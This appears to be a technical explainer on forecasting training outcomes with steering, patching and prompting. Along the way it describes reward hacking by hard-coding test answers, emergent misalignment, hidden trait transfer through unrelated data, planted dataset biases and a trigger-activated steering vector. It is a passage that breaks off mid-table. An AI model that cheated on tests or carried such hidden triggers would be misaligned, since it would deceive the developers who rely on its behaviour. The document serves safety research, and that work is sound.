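# Using inference-time causal interventions to forecast whether a training intervention will work

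## What is being forecast, and with which experiments

Developers mostly change a language model's behaviour by training it further. They show it new examples or reward some of its answers, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. Any such deliberate change to the weights is a training intervention. Researchers can also change a model's behaviour for a single run without changing its weights, by editing either the input text or the numbers the model computes as it runs. These are inference-time interventions ("inference" means running a model rather than training it), and they take far less compute than a training run. If their results predicted the effects of training, developers could test many ideas this way and use training only for the promising ones.

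Suppose a team wants to teach a model Python from a set of worked solutions, many of which cheat by hard-coding the answer that the visible test expects, so they fail on any other input. The team can't repair the data. It has ten ideas for keeping the model from learning to cheat, but it can do only three training runs. Suppose also that all ten ideas are versions of inoculation prompting, which means asking for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts so that the model learns less of it for ordinary prompts. Each idea is then a different wording of a request to cheat. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on similar data. The choice of wording matters. A different paper with the same main title, by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), studied emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on narrowly flawed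 data (here, code with security holes). Training prompts that mentioned malice prevented almost all of it, while prompts that mentioned being evil did somewhat worse.

The low-compute test is to give the untrained model each of the ten prompts, count how often it cheats, and train with the three that produce the most cheating. That count is the prompt's elicitation strength. Researchers already choose prompts this way. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) generated ten rephrasings of a prompt that had failed to elicit misbehaviour and kept the one that elicited the most, "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor." The ranking is useful only if the top three prompts do better in training than three chosen at random.

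### Interventions on a running model

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a vector (a list of numbers) for each token through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and token position is an activation. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron or MLP, which works on each position separately. Both parts add to the vector they receive. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the step from layer ℓ to the next, for the token at position t, as

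r_{ℓ+1}(t) = r_ℓ(t) + Attn_ℓ(r_ℓ)_t + MLP_ℓ(r_ℓ(t)),

leaving out some normalisation. The running sum r is the residual stream, and one trip from input to output is a forward pass. Since every later layer reads from the residual stream, it is the most common place to intervene at run time. The drawback, as *MetaSteer* (2026) points out, has the same cause: a change there can affect many later computations at once.

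Steering adds a fixed vector v to an activation h, scaled by a coefficient α:

h′ = h + αv.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Let h = (2, 1) be the activation, and let v = (0.6, 0.8) be a direction of length 1 associated with cheating. Researchers often find such a direction by averaging activations over examples that show the behaviour and subtracting the average over examples that don't. With α = 5, the steered activation h + αv is (5, 5), which is further along the cheating direction. With α = −2, it is (0.8, −0.6).

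Ablating the direction v means computing how much of it h contains (2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2) and subtracting that amount, which gives (0.8, −0.6), the same result as steering with α = −2. The activation (1, 3) contains 3 units of v, so ablation would subtract 3 units, while steering would still subtract 2.

One can also ablate a component, such as an attention head (one of the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer). Suppose the stream holds (1, 2) and a head adds (3, 0), for a total of (4, 2). Zero ablation sets the head's contribution to zero, which leaves (1, 2). Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many prompts, say (2, 0), which gives (3, 2). Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on some other prompt, say (−1, 0), which gives (0, 2). Zero is an arbitrary value, so zero ablation can produce activations far from those the model normally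 computes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies between prompts and keep what is constant, such as generic grammar.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) treats all three as patching with different sources. In its narrower, more usual sense, patching means copying an activation from one forward pass into another to see whether the behaviour carries over too. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), the model first runs on "The Louvre is in" and its activations are saved. It then runs on "The Colosseum is in" with one activation overwritten by the saved one, and the experimenter measures how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so any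 effect comes from information about the landmark.

To put invented numbers on that, let the metric m be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". Say m is 4 on the Louvre prompt, −4 on the Colosseum prompt and 2 on the Colosseum prompt after patching. Zhao's normalised patch score divides the shift by the gap between the two original runs:

(2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 6/8 = 0.75.

The patch has moved the output three quarters of the way. Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. These tests can give different results. For example, if either of two heads can do a job alone, patching a good activation into either one restores the behaviour, but disrupting only one changes nothing. Causal tracing is a version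 of patching that corrupts the input with random noise. A circuit is the set of components and connections that such experiments identify as carrying out a task.

Prompts count as interventions too. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) calls prompting an input-level intervention and steering a representation-level one, both aimed at controlling a model without changing its weights. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) describes prompting as itself a form of activation steering, which strongly affects the activations of some tokens and barely affects others, a pattern that popular steering methods fail to reproduce. Including prompts is also useful because the best-scored evidence that a low-compute test can forecast a training run, from Wichers and colleagues, concerns prompts.

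### The training runs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further on pairs of prompts and written responses, raising the probability of each response given its prompt. Updating every weight takes a lot of compute and memory, so many teams use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small correction to each, the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, a correction of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA can be combined with any of the training objectives below.

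Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, a preferred one y_w and a rejected one y_l. Its loss for one pair is

−log σ( β [ log π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) − log π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) ] ),

where π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, β a scale factor, and σ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model raises the preferred response, relative to where it started, by more than it raises the rejected one.

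In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program or a learned reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common variant that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. When all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the comparison gives no signal for favouring one over another.

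Model editing tries to change single facts. The best-known method, ROME, makes a small change to one matrix in one MLP layer so that the model completes "Paris is located in" with a chosen false answer. A good edit also holds for paraphrases and doesn't alter related facts, such as Marseille being in France. Unlearning changes weights to remove knowledge or an ability, ideally so thoroughly that no prompt brings it back. Inoculation prompting does not achieve this, since in the second *Inoculation Prompting* paper, telling an inoculated model "You write secure code" was enough to bring back the broad misbehaviour.

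A forecaster has to know which of these methods will be used. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model in nine ways and measured how often it followed a passage in its prompt that contradicted its memory. On one test, averaged over four repeated runs each, the rate rose by 0.006 with a GRPO recipe that rewarded correct answers, by 0.063 with SFT on conflicting passages, and by 0.092 with DPO. The recipes also differed in data and budget, so the objective alone doesn't account for the gaps. A single measurement on the starting model gives the same number before all nine runs, so a forecast based only on that number will be badly wrong about some of them.

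### Four questions for a diagnostic

A diagnostic is any quantity measured before training to make the forecast. It may work well for one of the following questions and badly for another.

A yes-or-no forecast of whether training will work or do harm needs a threshold. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) count a failure such as sycophancy as having emerged only when fine-tuning raises it by a statistically significant amount that also exceeds the drift harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model. The team with ten prompts needs only a ranking that is good enough near the top.

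One thing to forecast is the size of the effect that training will have. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) predicts what a model will learn from a dataset by adding the dataset's average activation to the model's activations before training. For a dataset with a hidden bias towards Ronald Reagan, the method predicted that the model would name Reagan as its favourite leader 22.0% of the time, up from 9.4%. After training, the model named him 98.4% of the time. The forecast was good enough to flag the dataset, but much too low to be a useful estimate of how biased the model would become.

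One thing to forecast is where in the model training should act. Patching finds the layers that carry a piece of information, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that this does not predict which layers to change in model editing.

A forecast can also cover what training will change besides the target behaviour. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) separates the self-effect of steering, on the behaviour it targets, from its cross-effects on all other behaviours, and tries to predict the cross-effects in advance. However, it predicts the behaviour of a steered model. A fine-tuned model may show different side effects, so the predictions still have to be checked against fine-tuned models.

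### Forecasting an outcome and reproducing one

A prospective forecast is a prediction of a training run's outcome, fixed before the run starts. In retrospective recovery, the run is already over, and a researcher intervenes on the model from before the run to measure how much of the known change the intervention reproduces.

Gupta and Gupta report a clear case of recovery. They steered their starting model along a direction associated with following the prompt, and on 137 questions the share of answers that followed it rose from 0.467 to 0.584. The DPO-trained model reached 0.759 on the same questions. Steering therefore recovered

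(0.584 − 0.467) / (0.759 − 0.467) = 0.117 / 0.292 ≈ 40%

of the gain from training, or 35% at a gentler setting that passed all their checks for side effects. They had estimated the direction before training anything, so part of the exercise looked forward. The 40% did not, because the trained model's score sits in the denominator. The same starting model, with the same response to steering, also went into the GRPO runs that gained next to nothing. Anyone who had seen the steering result and predicted success would have been right about DPO and wrong about GRPO.

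This is why recovery can't test a screen, the low-compute test used to decide which candidates get a full training run. A screen can pass candidates that later fail or reject ones that would have worked. Recovery studies usually start from a training run that changed something, so they provide little evidence about either error. Recovery is still useful evidence that steering and training act on the same mechanisms, which is a reason to hope for good forecasts.

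It can be unclear whether a prediction was made without using the result of training. Wang and colleagues use only the untrained model to produce their predicted rates, but their method has a free coefficient α, and they report the best result over a range from 0 to 8. In one of their Reagan trials, the predicted rate was 15.6% at α = 1, 17.6% at α = 2 and zero at α = 3, a strength at which the model's text tends to collapse into repetition. If "best" means closest to the trained model's rate, then the forecast depends on the result it was meant to predict. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, a benchmark for steering itself, by choosing α once on separate calibration data and keeping it for every later test.

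Researchers usually test a forecaster on finished training runs whose outcomes are hidden from it. Few register a forecast before the run. Chen and colleagues fitted their forecaster on runs with 12 weaker models and scored it on five stronger ones, using datasets it had not seen. This is close to the situation of a team with a new model and new data.

### How to score a forecast

Pearson correlation (r) measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, and a useless forecast scores about 0. In four settings, Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly a prompt elicited a behaviour and how well it inoculated against it. Correlation ignores scale, so predictions that were always a tenth of the true effect would still score 1. It also requires the predictions to vary. In a fifth setting, none of the inoculation prompts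 elicited any cheating from the untrained model, so elicitation strength could not be used to rank them.

Variance explained (R²) is the fraction of the spread in outcomes that a predictor accounts for. Guessing the average outcome every time scores 0. With one predictor and a straight-line fit, R² is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.57 explains about a third of the variance and one of 0.90 explains about four fifths. When Hase and colleagues predicted the success of ROME edits, the choice of edited layer explained 94.7% of the variance and the causal tracing result explained 1.6%.

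AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies to yes-or-no outcomes. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case where the event happened received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case where it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering scores 1.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, which is easy to beat when the event is rare. Only about 22% of Chen and colleagues' test cases showed the failure in question, so always answering "no" would be right about 78% of the time, and always forecasting 22% would score about 0.17. A forecaster who scored 0.20 on those cases would do better than one who always forecast 50%, but worse than one who knew only how often the failure occurs and always forecast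 that rate.

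## Why editing activations can resemble training

A steering experiment can forecast a training run only if the two change the model's computations in similar ways, and one kind of weight change has exactly the same effect as steering.

### A constant vector is a bias term

Much of a language model consists of linear layers. A linear layer multiplies its input z by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b, a fixed vector that is the same for every input:

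y = Wz + b.

Steering adds a vector v to the output, which gives

(Wz + b) + v = Wz + (b + v).

If steering adds a vector v to the output of a linear layer with bias b, the layer gives the same output for every input as it would if training had changed only its bias, from b to b + v. Many language models leave out the bias, in which case b is zero and steering adds a bias of v.

Training usually changes W too. If it adds ΔW to the weights and Δb to the bias, the output for input z shifts by

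s(z) = ΔWz + Δb,

which depends on z. Let z̄ be the average input. Then the shift has two parts:

s(z) = (ΔWz̄ + Δb) + ΔW(z − z̄).

The part in the first brackets is the same for every input, so a steering vector can copy it exactly. The remaining part averages to zero and varies across inputs, so no constant vector at this layer can copy any of it. *Why Steering Works* (2026) sorts the methods the same way. Steering changes only b, LoRA changes W through its thin matrices, and ordinary fine-tuning of a layer changes both.

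The smallest possible LoRA update has rank 1. It is the product of a column u and a row aᵀ, so the shift it causes is

ΔWz = u(aᵀz) = (a·z)u.

The direction u is fixed, and the input determines only how far the activation moves along it. Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8) and a·z is 4, 5 and 6 on three inputs. The shifts are then (2.4, 3.2), (3, 4) and (3.6, 4.8), and the constant vector (3, 4) accounts for 97% of their average squared length. If a·z is instead 0, 5 and 10, the best constant vector is still (3, 4), but it accounts for only 60%, and it would shift the activation on the first input, which training left unchanged. A rank-16 update sums sixteen such terms, each with its own direction and dependence on the input, so the direction of the total shift can also vary.

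A whole model is harder to analyse, because its MLPs are not linear and training changes many matrices at once. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, work out the comparison for the gated MLP that most current models use:

MLP(h) = W_d m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h).

Here φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For small changes, steering the input h has an effect of the same form as training W_g and W_u. For example, steering contributes W_gΔh in the same place that training contributes (ΔW_g)h. But training also changes W_d, which adds a term (ΔW_d)m that has no counterpart in steering before the MLP. Steering after the MLP can make up for this term, but it still misses training's changes to attention. In the Llama model they measured, the MLP's output was only 40–70% as large as the layer's full output. They therefore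 recommend steering at the end of each layer, after the attention and MLP outputs have joined the residual stream.

At that site, their method came within 0.2–0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, averaged over tasks and models, while training 0.04% as many parameters. This is evidence that changes to activations can replace changes to weights. However, the method learns a function that computes a different shift for each activation, so the result doesn't show that a fixed vector is enough.

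Training can make some changes that even this more flexible kind of steering can't, and vice versa. Adila and colleagues give the example of a layer that outputs x + F(x), where F(x) is x for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. Fine-tuning the layer's last matrix gives x + αF(x), so the output for x = −1 remains −1 whatever α is. Steering multiplies the whole sum by some β, so the outputs for x = 1 and x = −1 are 2β and −β, and their ratio is always −2. Neither method alone can change both the output at −1 and the ratio.

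### When training learns a near-constant shift

In theory, steering can imitate training if the learned shift is nearly the same for every input. Experiments are needed to determine whether real training runs learn such shifts.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied fine-tuned models that draw conclusions their training data only implied. For example, a model trained on the distances between "City 12345" and other cities may be able to name the city. They trained a rank-64 LoRA on one layer of Gemma 3 12B and recorded the vector it added at 40 token positions, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value, meaning that they lay along nearly the same line, so the update used roughly one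 direction even though its rank allowed 64.

Cosine similarity ignores length, though, and its absolute value ignores sign, so the finding shows that the direction u is fixed but not how much a·z varies. A better test is to average the recorded vectors into one constant vector and add it to the untrained model. On a task where the model has to describe a hidden function, this worked at early layers, but less consistently than the LoRA and with worse generalisation. Because the vector came from the trained update, this test recovers an effect of training rather than predicting it.

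Wang, Engels and colleagues also trained steering vectors directly, and found that adding the same vector to every prompt can produce behaviour that depends on the prompt. They wanted a model that chooses risky options only when a trigger appears in the prompt. A single vector, added at the last token of every prompt, achieved this almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. The vector probably changes the last token's attention queries so that they match the trigger, which has an effect only when the trigger is present. When the researchers restored the original queries at that token, the trigger stopped working. Steering may therefore be able to imitate training even when the training has to produce different behaviour on different prompts.

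The vectors were less predictable than the behaviour. Training runs that differed only in their random seed produced vectors with low cosine similarity. These vectors also had little in common with the obvious candidate, the activation for "London" minus the activation for the code name. Two vectors can point in different directions but have similar effects, so a forecaster should compare the behaviour they cause as well as their directions.

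One reason training might settle on a constant shift is that the shift lowers the loss on every training example at once, which is likely when all the examples share a theme. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models deliberately trained to have one odd property, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and the original it was fine-tuned from on ordinary web text, and averaged the difference between the two models' activations over the first few tokens. The web text was unrelated to the training data, but adding a scaled-up copy of this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text resembling that data. An AI agent that saw the results identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39%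 for an agent that could only chat with the models, using up to 50 prompts.

They then tested the effect of the constant shift in three models by replacing each fine-tuned activation's component along the shift with the untrained model's component. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three, so the shift had been lowering that loss. In two of the three, the loss on ordinary text fell, which suggests that the shift was a form of overfitting.

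Adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents made the traces much fainter, and adding two for every training document brought the steered text close to the baseline. General chat training left little or no readable trace. These results limit the bias-term argument, because most comparisons between steering and training use narrow datasets, where a large constant shift is most likely. A steering test on a planned dataset is more trustworthy if the dataset repeats one theme than if it covers many.

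Factors other than the breadth of the data also matter. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about cake baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted the runs so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to identify each quirk from the model's internals, including by steering with activation differences, as Minder and colleagues had done.

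The training method strongly affected how easy the quirks were to find. They were usually hardest or nearly hardest to find when the researchers had built them into the data for the model's original DPO stage instead of adding a separate round of training at the end. Quirks were also hard to find in models that had learned them from the outputs of another trained model. With one technique, in which a second language model answers questions about activations, accuracy averaged 16.3% on these models and 41.1% on those trained directly. Mixing an equal amount of unrelated data into the training had no consistent effect on that technique's accuracy, which fell in two of eight comparisons, rose in two and barely changed in four.

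These scores measure how recognisable a shift is, not how much of the behaviour it causes. A shift could be constant and still be hard to interpret. But two training runs can produce the same behaviour at the same rate and leave very different traces, so a match between steering and one training method is weak evidence that it will match another.

### How much of a trained gain steering recovers

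*Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (Lucchetti and Guha, 2024) is an early study that compares steering with fine-tuning. The model had to fill in a missing type annotation, such as one marking a Python variable as a string. The researchers took examples that the 1-billion-parameter model StarCoderBase got right, then renamed parts of the code or deleted other annotations until it got them wrong. They used the average difference in activations between the two versions as the steering vector. On new programs, this vector corrected 90% of the errors caused by renaming types, compared with 10% for a random vector. Fine-tuning on the same kind of example reached about the same accuracy within one pass through the data.

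The vector was not derived from the fine-tuned model, so this is a fair paired comparison. But it is only one pair, and it comes from the kind of edit on which steering did best. Steering corrected only 24% of the errors caused by renaming variables, and a random vector corrected 17%. Lucchetti and Guha did not report fine-tuning on those errors, so we can't tell whether training would also have corrected few of them.

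Gupta and Gupta provide a more detailed comparison in their study of whether a model follows its prompt when the prompt contradicts its memory. The 40% recovery from the previous section comes from the dose that worked best, α = 30, which also had noticeable side effects. The table gives the recovery at each dose and two measures of side effects. One is the KL divergence, which measures how far steering moves the model's next-token probabilities from their usual values, with 0 meaning no change. The other, in the last column, is the share of questions the model answers correctly from memory when the prompt contains no passage.

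| Dose α | Follows the prompt | Share of DPO gain recovered | KL divergence | KL, random vector of equal length | Correct from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.467 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.316 |
| 20 | 0.569 | 35% | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.312–0.324 |
| 30 | 0.584 | 40% | 0.170 | 0.095 | 0.298 |
| 40 | 0.562 | 33% | 0.303 | 0.181 | 0.282 |

(The range in the second row covers all doses up to 25.)

The researchers took a KL limit of 0.1 from earlier work, and steering exceeded it somewhere between α = 20 and α = 25. At α = 20, steering helped on 10.2% of the questions and hurt on none, and scores on two general knowledge and reasoning tests changed by about one standard error or less. Raising α from 20 to 30 increased recovery by five percentage points but more than doubled the KL divergence. Beyond α = 30, the benefit shrank and the side effects kept growing, so more steering would not have closed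 the gap to DPO.

To test whether training relied on the same direction, Gupta and Gupta subtracted it from the trained models. The DPO model's rate fell to 0.425, compared with 0.701 when they subtracted a random vector of the same length. The share of its answers that didn't clearly follow either source also rose, so the intervention did some general damage. The rate for a model trained by SFT on conflicting passages fell to 0.267, compared with 0.672 for a random vector. The direction barely changed during DPO (its cosine similarity with the original was at least 0.968), so training seems to have strengthened something the model already had.

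That is encouraging evidence that steering can imitate training, but it doesn't show which training runs will succeed. The researchers also identified the eight attention heads that mattered most for the task in the starting model and in several trained models. The GRPO models they checked used the same eight heads as the starting model but had barely improved. The lack of improvement is probably partly because all the sampled answers earned the same reward on 61.3% of the GRPO training questions, which gives GRPO no signal.

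In a small test in the same study, Gupta and Gupta tried to predict which individual questions DPO would flip from the memorised answer to the prompt's answer. How far the starting model's activation already lay along the steering direction predicted this with an AUROC of 0.636. The gap between the starting model's log-probabilities for the two answers was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.718, and combining the two measures made almost no difference. So although the direction recovered 35% of the average gain, it was of little use for predicting which questions would flip.

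Recovery is much higher in models that generate images and video. A diffusion transformer turns random noise into an image over many steps, predicting at each step how the noisy image should change. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, took public models that reinforcement learning had improved at tasks such as rendering requested text or pleasing human judges. They froze the original version of each model, added constant vectors to its layer outputs, and adjusted the vectors until the model's predictions matched those of the RL-trained version. The vectors varied with the layer and the stage of generation, among other things, but not with the prompt.

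On six image models, the vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the gain in reward, and on two video models, 89.8% and 111.9%. Recovery above 100% is possible because the vectors were fitted to match the trained model's predictions, not its reward. For one of the base models, the vectors contained 0.29 million numbers, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA they replaced. The vectors also reproduced side effects of training. RL training for human preference had cut one measure of colour intensity to 0.550 of its original value, and the vectors cut it to 0.542.

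The vectors don't depend on the prompt, so the frozen model must turn them into prompt-specific changes. Meral and colleagues traced this to attention, much as in the trigger example. When they replaced the text representations that the image tokens attend to with unsteered ones, only 20.5% of the gain in text rendering remained. The RL-trained model kept 26.4% of its gain under the same treatment, so steering and RL training both affected the image mainly through this path.

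These results are strictly recoveries, because fitting the vectors required the finished RL model. The results also include only successes. The researchers evaluated six public RL-trained video models and reported the two that had clearly improved on the reward in question. A forecaster would have had to consider all six without knowing which two had improved.

Meral and colleagues also tested vectors they hadn't fitted, made by averaging the difference in activations between each trained model and its original. These recovered between 12.2% and 79.0% of the gain, always well below the fitted vectors. For text rendering, the averaged vector recovered 21.5% and the fitted one 94.4%. A forecaster can't compute even these averages before training, and has to use differences between prompts instead. If a vector made from prompt differences has little effect, it may be the wrong vector, and training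 could still find a constant shift that works.

The researchers also ran RL on the original image model, training only the steering vectors. This achieved 104.6% of the RL-trained model's gain on text rendering and 103.6% of its gain on human preference. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that, for language models on mathematics, vectors trained with RL nearly matched full fine-tuning in most cases, and that LoRA usually closed the remaining gap. Both results confirm that a constant shift can be enough, but neither is a forecast, because each required an RL run to find the vectors.

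Supervised training on new content was harder to imitate. When fine-tuning taught an image model to draw a fictional person, constant vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness, and a LoRA with the same number of parameters recovered more. After RL, a LoRA of that size showed no detectable advantage over constant vectors. The difference fits the derivation, because strengthening an ability the model already has may require only adding a constant vector, while drawing a new face requires the model to compute something it couldn't before.

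### Steering vectors that pass from teacher to student

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data that appears unrelated to that trait. For example, researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it write sequences of numbers. They remove any sequence that might allude to cats and fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. In one experiment, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 67.7% of the time, up from 2.0%.

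*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a single vector. The instruction shifts the teacher's activations by a roughly constant amount, v_teacher, which subtly affects the numbers the teacher writes. The student can predict those numbers better if its own activations shift the same way. Adding v_teacher to the untrained model lowered its loss on the teacher's numbers, closing 32% of the gap to a model that could see the instruction. Training produces a similar shift in the student, v_student, which makes the student love cats too.

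Their interventions on both the teacher and the student support the account. When they removed v_teacher from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student. Adding v_student to the untrained model made it favour cats, and undoing the student's shift along v_student removed more than half of the trait. The last two results are recoveries, since v_student comes from the finished student. They are also incomplete, and Blank and colleagues don't claim that one vector explains the whole effect.

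As a control, the researchers steered teachers with random vectors and trained students on the numbers those teachers generated. The students' activations still shifted towards the teacher's vector, with a cosine similarity above 0.5 within 1,000 training steps. So training on a steered model's output can copy the steering into the student even when the vector has no particular meaning. Whether the student's behaviour changes recognisably depends on whether adding the vector to a running model has a recognisable effect.

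This suggests a forecast. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues computed v_teacher from the instruction, added it to the untrained model and measured how often the model named the animal. Separately, they trained a student for each animal. The two rates had a correlation of 0.752, and none of the four animals that steering failed to promote at all passed to a student. The peacock was a false alarm at first: steering worked well, but the student hadn't learned the preference after two passes through the data. After ten passes, it had. Of all the results here, this comes closest to a forecast, since the steering score used nothing from any trained student. The researchers don't report fixing their predictions before training, however, so it is a test on finished runs. (Injecting a dataset's average activation, the method behind the Reagan forecast, applies the same idea to data of any origin.)

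The forecast's accuracy also depends on how the student is trained. All of the successful students used LoRA with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. With plain gradient descent, which uses one step size for all weights, the preference for cats didn't transfer, even when the researchers tuned the run to reach a similar training loss. Under full fine-tuning, students of instructed teachers showed no more of the trait than the original model, across three models. Students of directly steered teachers did pick up the vector under full fine-tuning, but the similarity was lower (above 0.3) and their behaviour changed less. Because the steering score comes from the untrained model, it would predict transfer for a well-steered animal with all of these training methods, but the prediction would be correct only for LoRA with Adam.

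Blank and colleagues found a case outside language models where the bias-term account fails completely. A small network can learn to recognise handwritten digits with over 50% accuracy from another network's outputs on three extra units that have nothing to do with digits. When the researchers froze the weight matrices and trained only the biases, accuracy stayed near 10%, the level expected from guessing, so constant shifts can't produce what the small network learns from the other one.

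## Forecasting what a dataset will teach by injecting its average activation

Blank and colleagues could predict which animal preferences would pass to a student because they knew the instruction the teacher had received, but a developer who gets a dataset from somewhere else has only the examples. Wang and colleagues use the name Data2Behavior for the problem of predicting, without fine-tuning, what unintended behaviours a given model would learn from a given dataset. Their method, Manipulating Data Features (MDF), makes a steering vector from the dataset itself.

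### From examples to a predicted rate

The tester first runs the untrained model on n examples from the dataset and saves the activation at the last token of each one, at every layer. Attention lets the last token draw on everything before it, so its activation works as a rough summary of the example. The average at layer ℓ is

f_ℓ = (1/n) Σᵢ h_ℓ(xᵢ),

where h_ℓ(xᵢ) is the saved activation for example xᵢ. The tester then asks the model questions that could reveal the behaviour, such as "Who is your favourite leader?", and adds the average to the model's activations while it answers:

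a′_ℓ = a_ℓ + α f_ℓ.

The forecast is the share of answers that show the behaviour. Wang and colleagues sample ten answers to each question. To measure a bias, they count the answers that name the animal, person or place the bias concerns.

They inject the average activation at every layer, so they don't have to choose one. The injections build up in the residual stream from layer to layer.

Most steering vectors are differences between activations on two sets of examples, but f_ℓ is a plain average over one set. Wang and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the tester doesn't need a matching dataset without the bias. But f_ℓ also includes what the dataset shares with ordinary text. We can write f_ℓ = g + d, where g is the average activation on ordinary text in the same format and d is whatever sets this dataset apart, so MDF adds αg along with αd. If g is ten times as long as d,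 adding two units of d also adds twenty units of g, which contains no information about the bias and pushes the activations far from their normal values.

The evidence that d contains the hidden bias comes from the logit lens, which converts an intermediate activation into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. Wang and colleagues applied it to 200 examples from a dataset with a hidden bias towards New York City and 200 ordinary examples. The probability of "New York City" was about the same for both sets near the start of the text, but higher for the biased examples further along. If training also turns this signal into a roughly constant shift, as it can in subliminal learning, adding the average should imitate part of the training.

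### The Reagan dataset, step by step

The Reagan dataset has 8,747 examples. Researchers make this kind of data the same way as the cat data in the previous section, but with answers to ordinary requests instead of number sequences. In one example from this family of datasets, the request is for a rhyme scheme and the answer is "AAB".

Wang and colleagues averaged the activations for between 4 and 256 of these examples and injected the average into Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of answers that named Reagan.

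| Examples averaged | α = −2 | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 9.4 | 15.6 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| 32 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 18.8 | 21.4 | 3.2 |
| 256 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 9.4 | 16.6 | 17.6 | 10.0 |

Adding the average made the model name Reagan more often and subtracting it made the model name him less often, so the vector does contain something related to Reagan. Four examples were almost as good as 256. But at α = 3 the text started to break down, before the rate had got anywhere near the 98.4% that followed training. The forecast in the main results, 22.0%, captures only

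(22.0 − 9.4) / (98.4 − 9.4) = 12.6 / 89.0 ≈ 14%

of the rise. The generic part g may be to blame, since it limits how much of d the model can take before its text collapses. Wang and colleagues didn't test a version with g subtracted.

Wang and colleagues do not make clear in the main text whether they chose α by looking at the trained model's rate. An appendix gives a rule that a tester can follow before training: use the largest α between 0 and 8 at which the model still writes coherently and the behaviour shows most strongly.

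The published numbers are consistent with the appendix. For one of the safety datasets described below, the rate after training was 44.85%. The injection gave 46.90% at α = 1 and 52.10% at α = 2. Wang and colleagues reported 52.10%, the less accurate forecast, so they probably didn't use the trained outcomes to choose α.

However, a tester who always reports the highest rate over the range can never forecast that training will make a behaviour rarer. The range includes α = 0, which gives the untrained model's rate, so the highest rate can't be lower than that.

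### Predicted and actual rates

Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12b-it. They used LoRA fine-tuning for the biases and fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-14B for safety. They then gave the safety model 200 prompts designed to get harmful answers and used a classifier to count how often it complied. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Dataset | Before training | Forecast | After training |
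|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Panda bias | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | New York bias | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |
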